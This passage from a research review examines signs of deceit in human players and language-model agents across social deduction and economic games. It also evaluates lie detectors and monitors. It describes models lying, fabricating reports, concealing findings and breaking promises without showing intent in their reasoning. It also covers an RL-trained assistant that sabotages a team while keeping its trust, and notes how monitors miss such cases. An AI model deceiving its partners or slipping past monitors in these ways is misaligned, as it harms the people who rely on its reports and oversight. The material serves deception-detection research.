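The network did somewhat better than the players. Banerjee and colleagues also tried GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which hadn't trained on the labelled messages. It received the conversation, the state of the board, an older model's first attempt, and written criticism of that attempt. When GPT-4 wrote the criticism itself, it scored 22% higher than the receivers, or about 0.30. Criticism from three expert Diplomacy players helped less.

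This comparison is fairer than one based on betrayals, but it has limits. Receivers who must label each message think about deceit more than usual, so the scores may overstate how well ordinary listeners detect lies. Senders decide what counts as a lie, and one player may mark a half-truth that another would consider fair play. The 915 messages also come from one game and always involve its winner, who may be unusually good at lying or at judging others. The network has passed a test on a new game but has not been tested on another kind of conversation. GPT-4 had access to the board as well as the messages, so its score does not purely measure verbal signs.

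### Hidden roles on video

In Diplomacy, any player may betray any other. In The Resistance, a social deduction game, a hidden minority whose members know one another tries to disrupt the majority without being identified. Kumar, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied 26 games with five to eight players each in *Deception Detection in Group Video Conversations using Dynamic Interaction Networks*. Each of the 185 participants played only once, and the games lasted 38 minutes on average.

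The researchers had no transcripts. They used software to estimate from the videos who was looking at whom each second, and combined this with who was speaking. Their discussion of verbal behaviour is therefore about how much people spoke and whom they addressed, not what they said.

The deceivers, like the honest players, spoke to both groups about equally. But the deceivers looked less at fellow deceivers than at honest players, and paid less attention when fellow deceivers spoke. Honest players made no such distinction. Kumar and colleagues suggest that deceivers control their speech because everyone notices it, but neglect their gaze. Deceivers may also have more reason to watch the people they are trying to fool.

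Deceivers spoke less than honest players whether they won or lost. Gaze differed only in games the deceivers lost, when they looked around less and the other players looked at them less. This does not show that deceivers won by blending in, because the other players may have turned away from people they already suspected.

Kumar and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector that scores each player from a one-minute clip. Given a randomly chosen deceiver and honest player, it scores the deceiver higher about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for the best combination of earlier methods. These percentages are based on ranking pairs of players, so they can't be compared with the 54% accuracy rate of Bond and DePaulo's judges.

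The result is probably somewhat optimistic. The test participants were new to the detector, but the researchers chose its main features after comparing deceivers with honest players in the whole dataset, which included those participants. The researchers also tested the detector only on The Resistance. The gaze pattern depends on deceivers knowing each other, so it would not help detect a lone deceiver. Text chat has no gaze to observe, although a detector could record who replies to whom.

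### Promises for money

Players in an online game have little to lose by lying, whereas contestants on some television shows lie for large sums in front of an audience. In the final of the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

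In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) examined whether the wording of a contestant's promise predicted the choice to split or steal. Almost any contestant will say something reassuring, so the researchers looked at how firmly the statement committed the speaker. They distinguished explicit statements from implicit ones, and unconditional statements from conditional ones. To illustrate, "I will split" is explicit and unconditional, "I will split if you do" adds a condition, and "I'm not the sort of person who steals" only implies a promise.

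Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to split. The proposed reason is that people dislike lying outright, so someone who plans to steal can choose words they could later defend as true. This avoids the lying cost in Kartik's model. In the terms of the first section, they prefer equivocation to falsification.

Avoiding a firm promise is a more specific sign of deceit than a cheerful tone, and there is a theory to explain it. But the evidence is an association among the contestants of one programme. The sign also depends on a dislike of lying, and some deceivers don't mind lying. A contestant who has heard of the finding can also make a firmer promise to avoid detection.

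*Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) asked experimental subjects to watch a similar television game and estimate how likely each player was to cooperate, before and after the players talked. The subjects correctly expected more cooperation from players who volunteered a promise. This supports the idea that the circumstances of a promise carry information, but whether a promise is volunteered is a different feature from its wording, which was the feature studied in *Golden Balls*. On average, the subjects rated cooperation as seven percentage points more likely for players who went on to cooperate than for those who didn't.

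## Verbal signs of deceit in language-model agents

People may sound different when they lie because of nerves, guilt and the effort of making things up, but these causes may not apply to language models. Models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can give the same model an honest role and a deceptive one in hundreds of games and compare what it writes. Most of the evidence comes from social deduction games, in which a prompt tells some of the agents to mislead the rest. An agent that learned to mislead because it was rewarded for it might write differently.

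### Factual claims in Among Us

In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks while a few impostors try to kill them without giving themselves away. When somebody finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the surviving players talk and then vote on whom to eject. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version with four to eight players, all copies of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.2. Each meeting had three rounds of statements, and the games produced 34,882 usable statements.

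The researchers sorted these statements by speech act, which is what a speaker does by saying something. A directive tries to get others to act, as in "Let's all check Electrical next." A representative commits the speaker to a factual claim, as in "I saw Red in Storage right before the report." Both groups mostly gave directives, which made up 98% of all statements. Factual claims accounted for 1.7% of the impostors' statements and 0.5% of the crewmates', as one would expect, since impostors have to explain where they were.

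The ratio of these two rates, 3.4, is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a sign should change a listener's suspicion. Suppose one of five players is an impostor. The odds that any particular player is the impostor are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A factual claim multiplies those odds by 3.4, giving 0.85, a probability of 0.85 / 1.85, or 46%. The speaker is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, but the other four players share the remaining 54%, so a listener who had to eject somebody would do best to choose the speaker.

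Players seldom make factual claims. If statements are independent, an impostor has only a 5% chance of making one in its three turns, and in about nine out of ten five-player meetings nobody makes one. Any other statement lowers suspicion only from 20% to 19.8%. With equal numbers of impostors and crewmates, a detector that relied on factual claims alone would be wrong about 48% of the time after a whole meeting.

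The labels are also doubtful. Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify the statements, after comparing it with two human coders on a sample of 50. The humans agreed with each other on 72% of the sample, and Gemini agreed with them equally often. These figures are hard to reconcile with 98% of the statements being directives. If both humans had called 49 of the 50 statements directives, they would have agreed on at least 48. They disagreed on 14, so at least one of them must have put seven or more statements in other categories.

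Gemini's consistency raises the same problem. Milkowski and Weninger ran it three times on all the statements, and it gave the same label each time for only 40.9% of them. If each run had labelled 98% of statements as directives, at least 94% of statements would have received the same label in all three. They consider the consistency high because nearly all the other statements got the same label in two of the three runs. But the roles differ by only 1.2 percentage points, which is much smaller than the disagreement between runs.

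Random labelling errors would usually make a real difference look smaller, so the true ratio could be higher than 3.4. Errors that depend on wording could also create a difference. "I saw Red in Storage, so let's vote for Red" is both a factual claim and a directive, but it gets only one label. If crewmates tend to add a proposal to what they report and impostors simply deny things, the classifier could find fewer factual claims among crewmates even if they make just as many. This might explain why it found so few, even though crewmates need to tell each other what they have seen.

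Milkowski and Weninger also report that impostors shifted towards factual claims just before an ejection. But the impostors' rate at that stage was 1.2%, lower than their overall rate of 1.7%. It was high only compared with the crewmates' rate, so it doesn't show that suspicion made impostors more defensive.

### Equivocation by honest and deceptive players

Gemini also sorted statements by form of deceit. Of the statements it coded, it labelled 91.2% as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and the rest were missing or unusable. These labels were more stable, with 87.2% identical across three runs. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training may have led to the high share of equivocation by discouraging outright falsehoods more than vagueness.

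To use equivocation as a sign of deceit, a listener needs to know how often honest players equivocate. The researchers seem to have coded honest players too, since they ran the classifier on the full dataset and plotted the forms of deceit by role. They report that equivocation dominated in every condition, but they don't give separate rates for impostors and crewmates in their discussion.

The list of categories includes one for unusable text but none for honest statements. One example of equivocation is a player saying they were near Storage but "didn't really see what happened", which an honest crewmate could truthfully say. If Gemini had to choose from this list, it would have counted such a crewmate as deceptive. The 91.2% may therefore largely reflect how vaguely Llama 3.2 talks in general.

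Equivocation was also more common in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57), which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But every ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting adds statements, so a count of equivocations would rise even if nobody changed how they spoke. No form of deceit predicted which side won.

Newer models produced almost the opposite pattern in a three-dimensional version of the game. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built this version in Minecraft for models that process both images and text. They coded the impostors' deceptive acts for six models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B. Many of these acts were physical, such as pretending to do a task. Falsification made up 91% to 98% of the verbal acts, depending on the model.

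The two studies define the categories differently. Ahn and colleagues count hedged speech as concealment and counter-accusations as falsification. Even so, equivocation and concealment together made up less than a tenth of verbal deceit for every model, so moving statements between those two categories would not remove the disagreement. However, a coding scheme based on specific deceptive acts may miss a lot of vague talk. Ahn and colleagues coded only impostors, so their figures don't provide a likelihood ratio either.

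The software around a model also affects how it deceives. When Ahn and colleagues added a planning step that set a long-term strategy, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B falsified substantially more than when they chose each move separately. A finding about how language models deceive may therefore depend on both the model and the software around it.

### Word choice in Chinese Werewolf

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of honest and deceptive wording so far. It covers 5,404 public statements from 150 12-player games of Chinese Werewolf. Four players are wolves, who know one another and kill somebody each night. The other eight are four ordinary villagers and four players with special powers, such as the seer, who learns each night whether one player is a wolf. Each day, the players debate and vote somebody out.

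The players were much stronger than Llama 3.2. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Plus.

Cui and colleagues counted 12 kinds of words with a custom dictionary. They first compared the whole wolf side with everyone else, then only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. In both comparisons, they adjusted for each model's usual style and the length of the statement.

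In another experiment, six models wrote a speech for a villager's turn in a recorded game. Each model wrote once as a villager and once as a wolf trying to speak like a villager, given the same preceding discussion both times. Four of the models had played in the original games, and the other two, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were newer.

The table shows how much more often wolves used each kind of word, in approximate dictionary hits per 100 words. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

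| Kind of word | Whole wolf side and whole good side | Ordinary wolves and villagers | Same model and discussion, wolf and villager prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.079 | +0.074 | +0.164 |
| Uncertainty | +0.081 | +0.072 | +0.053 |
| Hedging | +0.065 | +0.059 | +0.098 |
| References to oneself | +0.030 | +0.036 | +0.072 |
| References to others | +0.141 | +0.147 | +0.086 |
| Trust | +0.018 | +0.018 | +0.007 |
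| Emotional intensification | +0.145 | +0.139 | +0.095 |
| Logical reasoning | +0.072 | +0.056 | −0.043 |
| Aggression | −0.066 | −0.122 | – |
| Negation | +0.034 | – | – |
| Defensiveness | – | – | – |
| Game terms | – | – | −0.117 |

Excluding the special roles removes only the difference in negation. In the prompt experiment, the difference in aggression disappears and the difference in logical reasoning reverses. The remaining signs of deceit are more words expressing certainty, uncertainty, hedging and trust, more references to oneself and others, and more emotional intensification.

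The differences in emotional intensification come almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the difference between ordinary wolves and villagers falls from 0.139 to 0.002, and the difference in the experiment disappears. One wolf used *tai* to say that two matching reports were too much of a coincidence, and a villager used it to call a vote too absurd. The word may still be a sign of a wolf, but neither use is strong evidence of the speaker's emotions, so it would be a mistake to call it a sign of emotion.

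The other differences are real but very small. A difference of 0.074 certainty words per 100 words is about one extra certainty word in every 1,350 words. Even for emotional intensification, a randomly chosen wolf statement scores higher than a randomly chosen villager statement only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

The differences were somewhat clearer when three people who didn't know the speakers' roles rated 392 of the statements on scales from 0 to 3. After adjustment for model and length, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for disproportionate defence, 0.32 for presenting themselves as trustworthy, 0.26 for self-focus and 0.19 for emotional emphasis. They did not score higher for confident claims with little basis, although they used more certainty words. The researchers chose the first four scales partly because an earlier analysis, mostly of statements from the same games,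 had found differences on them, so the effects may be smaller in new games.

Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any of the statements were true. A wolf can make an accurate argument and a villager can say something false by mistake, so these are signs of playing a wolf, which is related to lying but different from it.

### How role, model and length create false signs

Comparing the entire wolf and good sides mixes deceit with differences in what players have to talk about. Seers report their inspections, so words about inspections could look like a sign of honesty. An honest villager, who has no inspections to report, would then look more like a wolf.

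Cui and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish villagers from the special roles on the good side. It was right 89.8% of the time, although neither group was on the deceptive side. The same method distinguished wolves from villagers 88.1% of the time, so a high score doesn't show that a classifier has learned to detect deceit. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers let statements from the same game appear in both the training and test data.

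Comparing only ordinary wolves and villagers removes the special roles, but wolves still know who their teammates are and want a different vote result than villagers do. They may refer to other players more often because they need to cast suspicion on someone, even when everything they say is true.

A better test would vary role and truthfulness separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset that does this, made up of statements by Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron-3 Super 120B and Qwen3.5-122B in games of Among Us. Another language model judged each statement against what the speaker knew. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to produce all 1,616 crewmate lies by replaying games and instructing the speaker to assert a particular falsehood.

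In this setting, a statement that a listener knows to be a lie is therefore strong evidence against the player who made it. The collection can't show whether vagueness is equally strong evidence, because the researchers excluded statements that were misleading but not false.

Differences between models can make a word look like a sign of deceit even if no model changes its wording when it deceives. Suppose one model uses "too" in 30% of its statements and another in 10%, whatever their roles. If the first model writes 70% of the wolf statements and 30% of the villager statements, the word will appear in 24% of wolf statements and 16% of villager statements. A detector would then treat "too" as a sign of a wolf, even though the difference comes from how often each model plays each role.

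In the Werewolf data, classifiers trained on one model's statements were right 95.9% of the time on those same statements, but only 52.7% on other models' statements. The second figure is little better than chance, so what the classifiers learned hardly carried over to other models. The gap between the two figures exaggerates the problem, though, because any classifier does better on its own training data.

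A model's usual style can also hide a real sign of deceit. In the recorded games, Qwen3-Max used fewer emotional intensifiers as a wolf than the average villager did across all the models. In the prompt experiment, it used more of them as a wolf than as a villager. A listener who compared it with the average villager would wrongly take it for a villager, but one who knew how it normally wrote might notice the increase.

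A longer statement is more likely to contain any given word. If a word makes up 1% of the words each side writes, it will appear at least once in about 39% of 50-word statements and 63% of 100-word ones. If wolves wrote longer statements, the word's presence would look like a sign of deceit. Counting hits per 100 words avoids this error, but short and long statements may still differ in content.

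The adjustment for length in the Werewolf study is also incomplete. The game platform cut off speeches at 240 characters, and 22% of the statements were at or near this limit, so a finished statement and one cut off long before its end could have the same recorded length. If deceivers tend to write less, adjusting for length also removes a sign that a listener could use.

### What an outside reader can detect

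To test whether a reader could tell the roles apart by wording, Cui and colleagues asked five language models to decide whether single statements came from wolves or villagers. Half of the 480 statements came from each group. With each statement, the judges also saw four labelled statements that the same model had made in other games, two as a wolf and two as a villager.

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
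| GLM-5.3 Flash | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.8% |

All five judges did better than chance, but the labelled examples helped considerably. Without them, the four judges that gave a usable answer for every statement were right between 53% and 60% of the time. A listener meeting an unfamiliar agent doesn't usually have labelled examples of it telling the truth and deceiving.

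With the examples, gpt-oss-120b caught 41% of the wolves and wrongly flagged about 20% of the villagers. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 34%. A factual claim in Milkowski and Weninger's games would raise it more, but gpt-oss-120b's flags are far more frequent than such claims. With groups of equal size, gpt-oss-120b's error rate is 39%, compared with just over 49% when judging a single statement by whether it makes a factual claim.

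*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs in a different kind of game. A person questions two language-model agents about a fictional incident, such as a break-in to an email account, knowing that exactly one of them may lie. In 415 completed sessions in Italian, the deceptive agent tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. A simple rule based on these signs identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time, while the human players did so 56.6% of the time.

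The task is easier here because the reader can compare the two agents directly. A listener with a single partner must decide how short or unhelpful an answer has to be before it is suspicious. If the rule scores each agent, and the scores of honest and dishonest agents follow bell curves of equal width, 75.6% corresponds to about 69% accuracy for one agent judged alone. That is close to the accuracy of the best Werewolf judges, although they read only one statement.

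### Human and model deceivers in Mafia

Similar games with human players let researchers test whether models hide better than people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. In the model games, two of the ten players were mafia members, who secretly killed other players at night. The human games had similar rules but between seven and twelve players. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, read each transcript up to a given day and guessed which two players were mafia. The next table shows how often at least one guess was right.

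| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% of 35 | 46.4% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51.4% of 35 | 57.1% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 68.8% of 32 | 73.9% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 62.5% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52.3% of 111 | 58.6% of 87 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

The detector correctly identified both mafia members in 8.1% of the model transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones, compared with 2.2% and 2.6% for random guessing. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do.

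The difference is too uncertain to support this conclusion. It reverses on day 4, although few games lasted that long. The totals also count the same game up to four times, and the researchers report no significance test. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the overall gap of 6.4 percentage points would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. Random guessing also does 2.5 points better on the human games because they had slightly fewer players on average.

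The detector could also use information other than what the players said. Mafia members kill only players outside the mafia, so anyone who dies at night must be innocent. In a ten-player game, a guesser who ruled out the victims and otherwise guessed at random would name at least one mafia member 46% of the time by day 3. On day 1, before any killings, the detector did worse than random guessing on games played by models and only slightly better than random on those played by humans.

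GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six. The transcript of a GPT-4o game contained roughly 30,000 words, and that of a human game about 430. Kao and colleagues argue that the longer transcripts didn't overwhelm the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could improve accuracy even if the extra text made detection harder. A fairer test would limit the models to messages as short as the human ones.

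How honest players write also affects the result. In one game, the detector accused an honest GPT-4o player called Ronny, partly for trying to redirect suspicion towards others. If all the models write long analyses of who might be guilty, the honest ones may sound as calculating as the mafia. The mafia would then be hard to identify even if they were not especially good at deception.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with newer players or a newer detector. Stronger models might be better both at deceiving and at spotting deceit in the transcripts, so the result for GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo doesn't show whether deceit would become easier or harder to detect.

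## Checking a partner's words against its moves and interests

Wording is a weak guide to deceit, partly because a deceiver can easily change it. A listener can instead compare a message with what the speaker does next, what the speaker knew at the time, or what the speaker would gain if the listener believed it. For example, a teammate in a shared kitchen who promises one thing and does another has broken the promise, however sincere it sounded.

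Diplomacy suits this kind of check, because messages often name specific moves that the final orders then confirm or contradict.

### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector called CTRL-D that looks for Diplomacy proposals that serve the proposer at the listener's expense. It relies on Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that Meta released in 2022. Part of Cicero is a value function, which estimates a player's future reward from the state of the board and everybody's orders. CTRL-D works in four steps:

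1. A parser turns the message into moves. In one lie from the data, Austria offered to support an attack on Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria. Austria's support is the promised move, and the listener's support is the requested one.
2. The program finds an alternative for each side. For the listener, this is a move that Cicero would consider good without the proposal. For the proposer, it is a move that breaks the promise.
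3. The value function estimates what each side would get under different combinations of these moves. This is the counterfactual part, since most of the combinations never happen.
4. A neural network combines three of the resulting differences with a numerical summary of the message's text, and decides whether the message is a lie.

The three differences are called bait, switch and edge:

- bait = listener's value if it follows the proposal − listener's value if it sticks to its own plan, assuming that the proposer keeps the promise
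- switch = listener's value if the proposer keeps the promise − listener's value if the proposer breaks it, assuming that the listener follows the proposal
- edge = proposer's value if the listener follows the proposal − proposer's value if the listener sticks to its own plan, assuming that the proposer breaks the promise

In the paper's opening example, Italy falsely tells France that it will move its army from Tyrolia to Munich, which would threaten Germany. France believes this and loses Burgundy, and later Marseilles, to Germany. If France had detected the lie, it could have defended Burgundy and would not have had to disband an army.

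The paper gives no values for this example, so the ones below are invented. Suppose France can either defend Burgundy or rely on Italy and attack elsewhere.

| France | Italy | Value to France | Value to Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks elsewhere | Moves to Munich | 30 | 22 |
| Attacks elsewhere | Breaks its promise | 12 | 25 |
| Defends Burgundy | Moves to Munich | 22 | 20 |
| Defends Burgundy | Breaks its promise | 20 | 18 |

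The bait is 30 − 22 = 8, the switch is 30 − 12 = 18 and the edge is 25 − 18 = 7. All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to France, harmful to France if Italy is lying, and useful to Italy if France believes it.

None of the three differences compares what Italy gets by keeping its promise with what it gets by breaking it. Here Italy gains 3 by breaking it. If the move to Munich were worth 35 to Italy instead of 22, Italy would have a good reason to keep its promise, but bait, switch and edge would stay the same. Some of this incentive may still affect these differences through the choice of Italy's alternative move.

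CTRL-D raised only one false alarm in the main test, over Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

### How many lies the detector catches

For training and testing, Wongkamjan and colleagues used the Diplomacy games whose players had labelled their own lies. The test covered 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. For comparison, they gave each message, the board and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. In one version, they asked it directly whether the message was deceptive. In the other, they had it compare the predicted orders with the message, and flagged the message if at least half the orders didn't fit.

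| Detector | Precision (share of flags that are correct) | Recall (share of lies caught) |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D, with parsing errors corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, asked directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparing orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Older neural network, using messages and players' relative strength | 26.3% | 17.1% |

When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages. Its precision was 9.5%, barely above the 8% that random flagging would give. It often treated a difference from Cicero's predicted orders as a contradiction, even though a player usually has several reasonable moves.

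CTRL-D raised only 20 flags, of which 19 were correct, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The test sample also contained more lies than the 50 or so that a random 1,000 messages from this collection would usually include. At that base rate, the same catch and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 92%.

CTRL-D missed 61 lies. In 41 of them, the parser found no moves to evaluate, and these were other kinds of lies, such as false excuses or feigned loyalty. Correcting the parser's errors in the other 20 by hand let CTRL-D catch five more. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted high recall because they hoped to make players stop and think about any suspicious proposal. CTRL-D falls short of that goal because it misses three quarters of lies, but a player who gets a warning has good reason to take it seriously.

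They also ran the detectors on a larger collection of games between people and Cicero, which has no lie labels, so human reviewers checked the flagged messages against the senders' final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and 72.7% of its flags were correct. The order-comparing version of Llama flagged 6.6%, and 28.2% of its flags were correct. Per 1,000 messages, Llama caught about 19 deceptive ones to CTRL-D's 10, but raised about 47 false alarms to CTRL-D's four.

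CTRL-D uses both the text and the three differences, and the paper reports no version that uses only the text or only the differences, so it is unclear how much the value function contributes. A stronger language model might also do much better than Llama 3.1 8B.

### Cicero's record of keeping its word

An earlier study with the same lead author, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), looked at Cicero as a possible deceiver. In its 24 games, people filled 69 of the places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The people knew that they were playing with a computer, but not which players it controlled.

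People entered their planned moves before each round of talks, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. The researchers could then compare each player's plan with the moves mentioned in messages and with the final orders. They counted a broken commitment when a player said it would make a move and then didn't order it. They counted persuasion when a player ordered a move that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan.

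| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) |

Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. Yet people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

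The players also labelled their own lies. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people, although they broke slightly fewer commitments to Cicero. The two measures can differ because a player can lie about a third party or about their feelings towards an ally without promising a move.

The automatic check for broken commitments was also unreliable. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, it caught 71% of broken commitments, but only 51% of its flags were correct. If the parser misreads people's messages more often than Cicero's, that could account for some of the difference between people and Cicero. The check also counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment if the player doesn't mention it, and it can't detect a false promise of alliance that names no move.

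Cicero was built for one game and is now several years old, so these rates are weak evidence about the language models people use today.

### Broken promises among language-model agents

A record of what an agent planned before it spoke can help distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind. The Cicero study used such plans only to measure persuasion. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, used them to classify broken promises. In one experiment, groups of five agents played six economic games for 10 rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move.

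| Announcement compared with plan | Action compared with announcement | Shi's category |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Fully honest |
| Same | Different | Impulsive deception |
| Different | Different | Premeditated deception |
| Different | Same | Intended deception |

Most broken promises in these repeated games were premeditated. Agents broke promises much more often in some games than in others, and none of the three models, versions of Claude, GPT and Llama, was consistently honest or deceptive. Agents became more honest over the rounds in some conditions and less honest in others. A partner's record in one game may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct in another.

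Some groups mixed the models. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, diners split the bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. A single Llama agent among GPT or Claude agents earned less than they did, and the gap was wider when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi attributes this to a difference in how the models treat announcements. The agents' ratings of how much they trusted each other did not predict who would do well.

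In another experiment, nine models played single rounds after everyone had announced a move. When they broke a promise, their written reasoning usually showed no awareness of deceiving anyone, so a monitor that searches the reasoning for deceptive intent would miss most cases.

For most models, these broken promises also tended to raise the agent's own payoff without leaving the group worse off. In a fishing game, some agents caught fewer fish than they had announced, which kept the total catch below the level at which the stock would collapse. A detector that flagged every broken promise would label these agents non-cooperative even though they helped the group.

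In the final experiment, four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered food and water for a shared settlement and could send any messages they liked instead of making formal announcements. Each agent saw only its own region, so the others depended on its reports. Software compared each report with a log of what the agent had found, and a language model read the agents' private plans to judge whether any deception was premeditated.

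| Agents' private goals | Deceptive messages | Agent turns with premeditated deception |
|---|---|---|
| All aligned with the group's survival | 28.7% | 4.8% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 10.2% |
| All competitive | 21.7% | 24.7% |

Agents whose goals matched the group's sent the highest share of deceptive messages. Most of this deception was unplanned, and in all three conditions agents made up more information as the settlement's supplies ran low. Some of these false reports may be errors, because a mismatch with the log doesn't show why the report was false.

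Competitive agents planned more deception but sent fewer messages. Some planned to hide what they had found and then said nothing, which a check on messages can't detect. To catch this, a monitor would need to know what the agent had found, and would need to see its private plan to show that the silence was deliberate.

### Measuring deceit by its effect on beliefs

To capture concealment as well as falsehoods, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, score the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's statements. They divide the situation into facts that are either true or false, and a language model estimates from the dialogue which ones the listener believes. The score, which they call belief misalignment, is:

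belief misalignment = (false beliefs at the end − false beliefs at the start) / number of messages from the speaker

In one of their dialogues, a buyer at first wrongly believes that a house has a garage and a basement. After three honest messages from the seller, all the buyer's beliefs are correct, so the score is (0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67. A negative score means the speaker brought the listener closer to the truth.

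In another dialogue, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. The agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel", and is just as vague about weight and battery life. The customer ends up wrongly believing that the laptop has a touchscreen, is light and has a long battery life. The agent scores 0 on measures that count deceptive statements, but Abdulhai and colleagues report a belief misalignment of 0.6. They don't list the starting beliefs that their formula requires, so this figure seems to be the share of the customer's five beliefs that were false at the end.

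Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues between language models. Their ratings were used to see which measure best matches human judgement. The dialogues covered a house sale, nutrition advice, charity fundraising and bargaining over items.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Total change in beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it | 0.74 |
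| Share of messages that a language model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of messages that contain a falsehood | 0.61 |
| Language model's rating of deceptiveness | 0.58 |

Belief misalignment correlates best with human ratings, but its lead is uncertain. With 60 dialogues, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.87. The second-best measure doesn't depend on the truth at all and correlates almost as well, so the human raters may have been responding partly to how much the speaker changed the listener's mind.

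One of the researchers' examples also shows a problem with the measure. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has no passionate team and has not yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score of 0.25 to these omissions. But their list of beliefs shows that the donor already held false beliefs about both at the start, so neither adds to the score. The score comes from two other beliefs. One is that the charity isn't planning a community kitchen. The worker talks about the kitchen throughout, so the model that estimates the donor's beliefs probably made a mistake.

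The formula counts changes, so it gives no weight to concealment that keeps an existing false belief in place. For example, the server-room colleague in the first section, who lists every green light but omits the amber one, could score 0 if the engineer already believed all the lights were green.

Explicit instructions to lie also had inconsistent effects. In the house-sale task, telling the models to lie lowered belief misalignment in four of the eight, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overridden the instruction, but an unreliable measure could produce the same pattern.

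Even a perfect version could not tell an honest mistake from a lie.

### A saboteur who says nothing

Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, look for a malicious teammate that never sends a message, so its wording offers no clues. In their data, 25 teams of three people each play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant that only picks answers. The assistant is helpful for the first 10 rounds. It then follows a policy trained with reinforcement learning to damage the team without losing too much trust, and attacks in 260 of the remaining 375 rounds across all teams. It may agree with the team when everyone is right, but side with the players who are wrong when the team is split.

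The researchers gave language models a record of the game that left out the questions but included everyone's answers, the people's chat and how much influence each person gave the others. They then asked the models whether the assistant was malicious. Half of the longer samples came from the helpful phase, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Observer | Accuracy with 10 rounds | Accuracy with 5 rounds |
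|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.4% | 50.0% without written reasoning, 82.6% after further training |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | – |

When given only one round, the models classified every assistant as harmless. After further training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1 mini caught every attack but also flagged 17.8% of harmless rounds. To reduce these false alarms, the researchers required several suspicious rounds before flagging the assistant. Accuracy was highest, at about 78%, when they required three.

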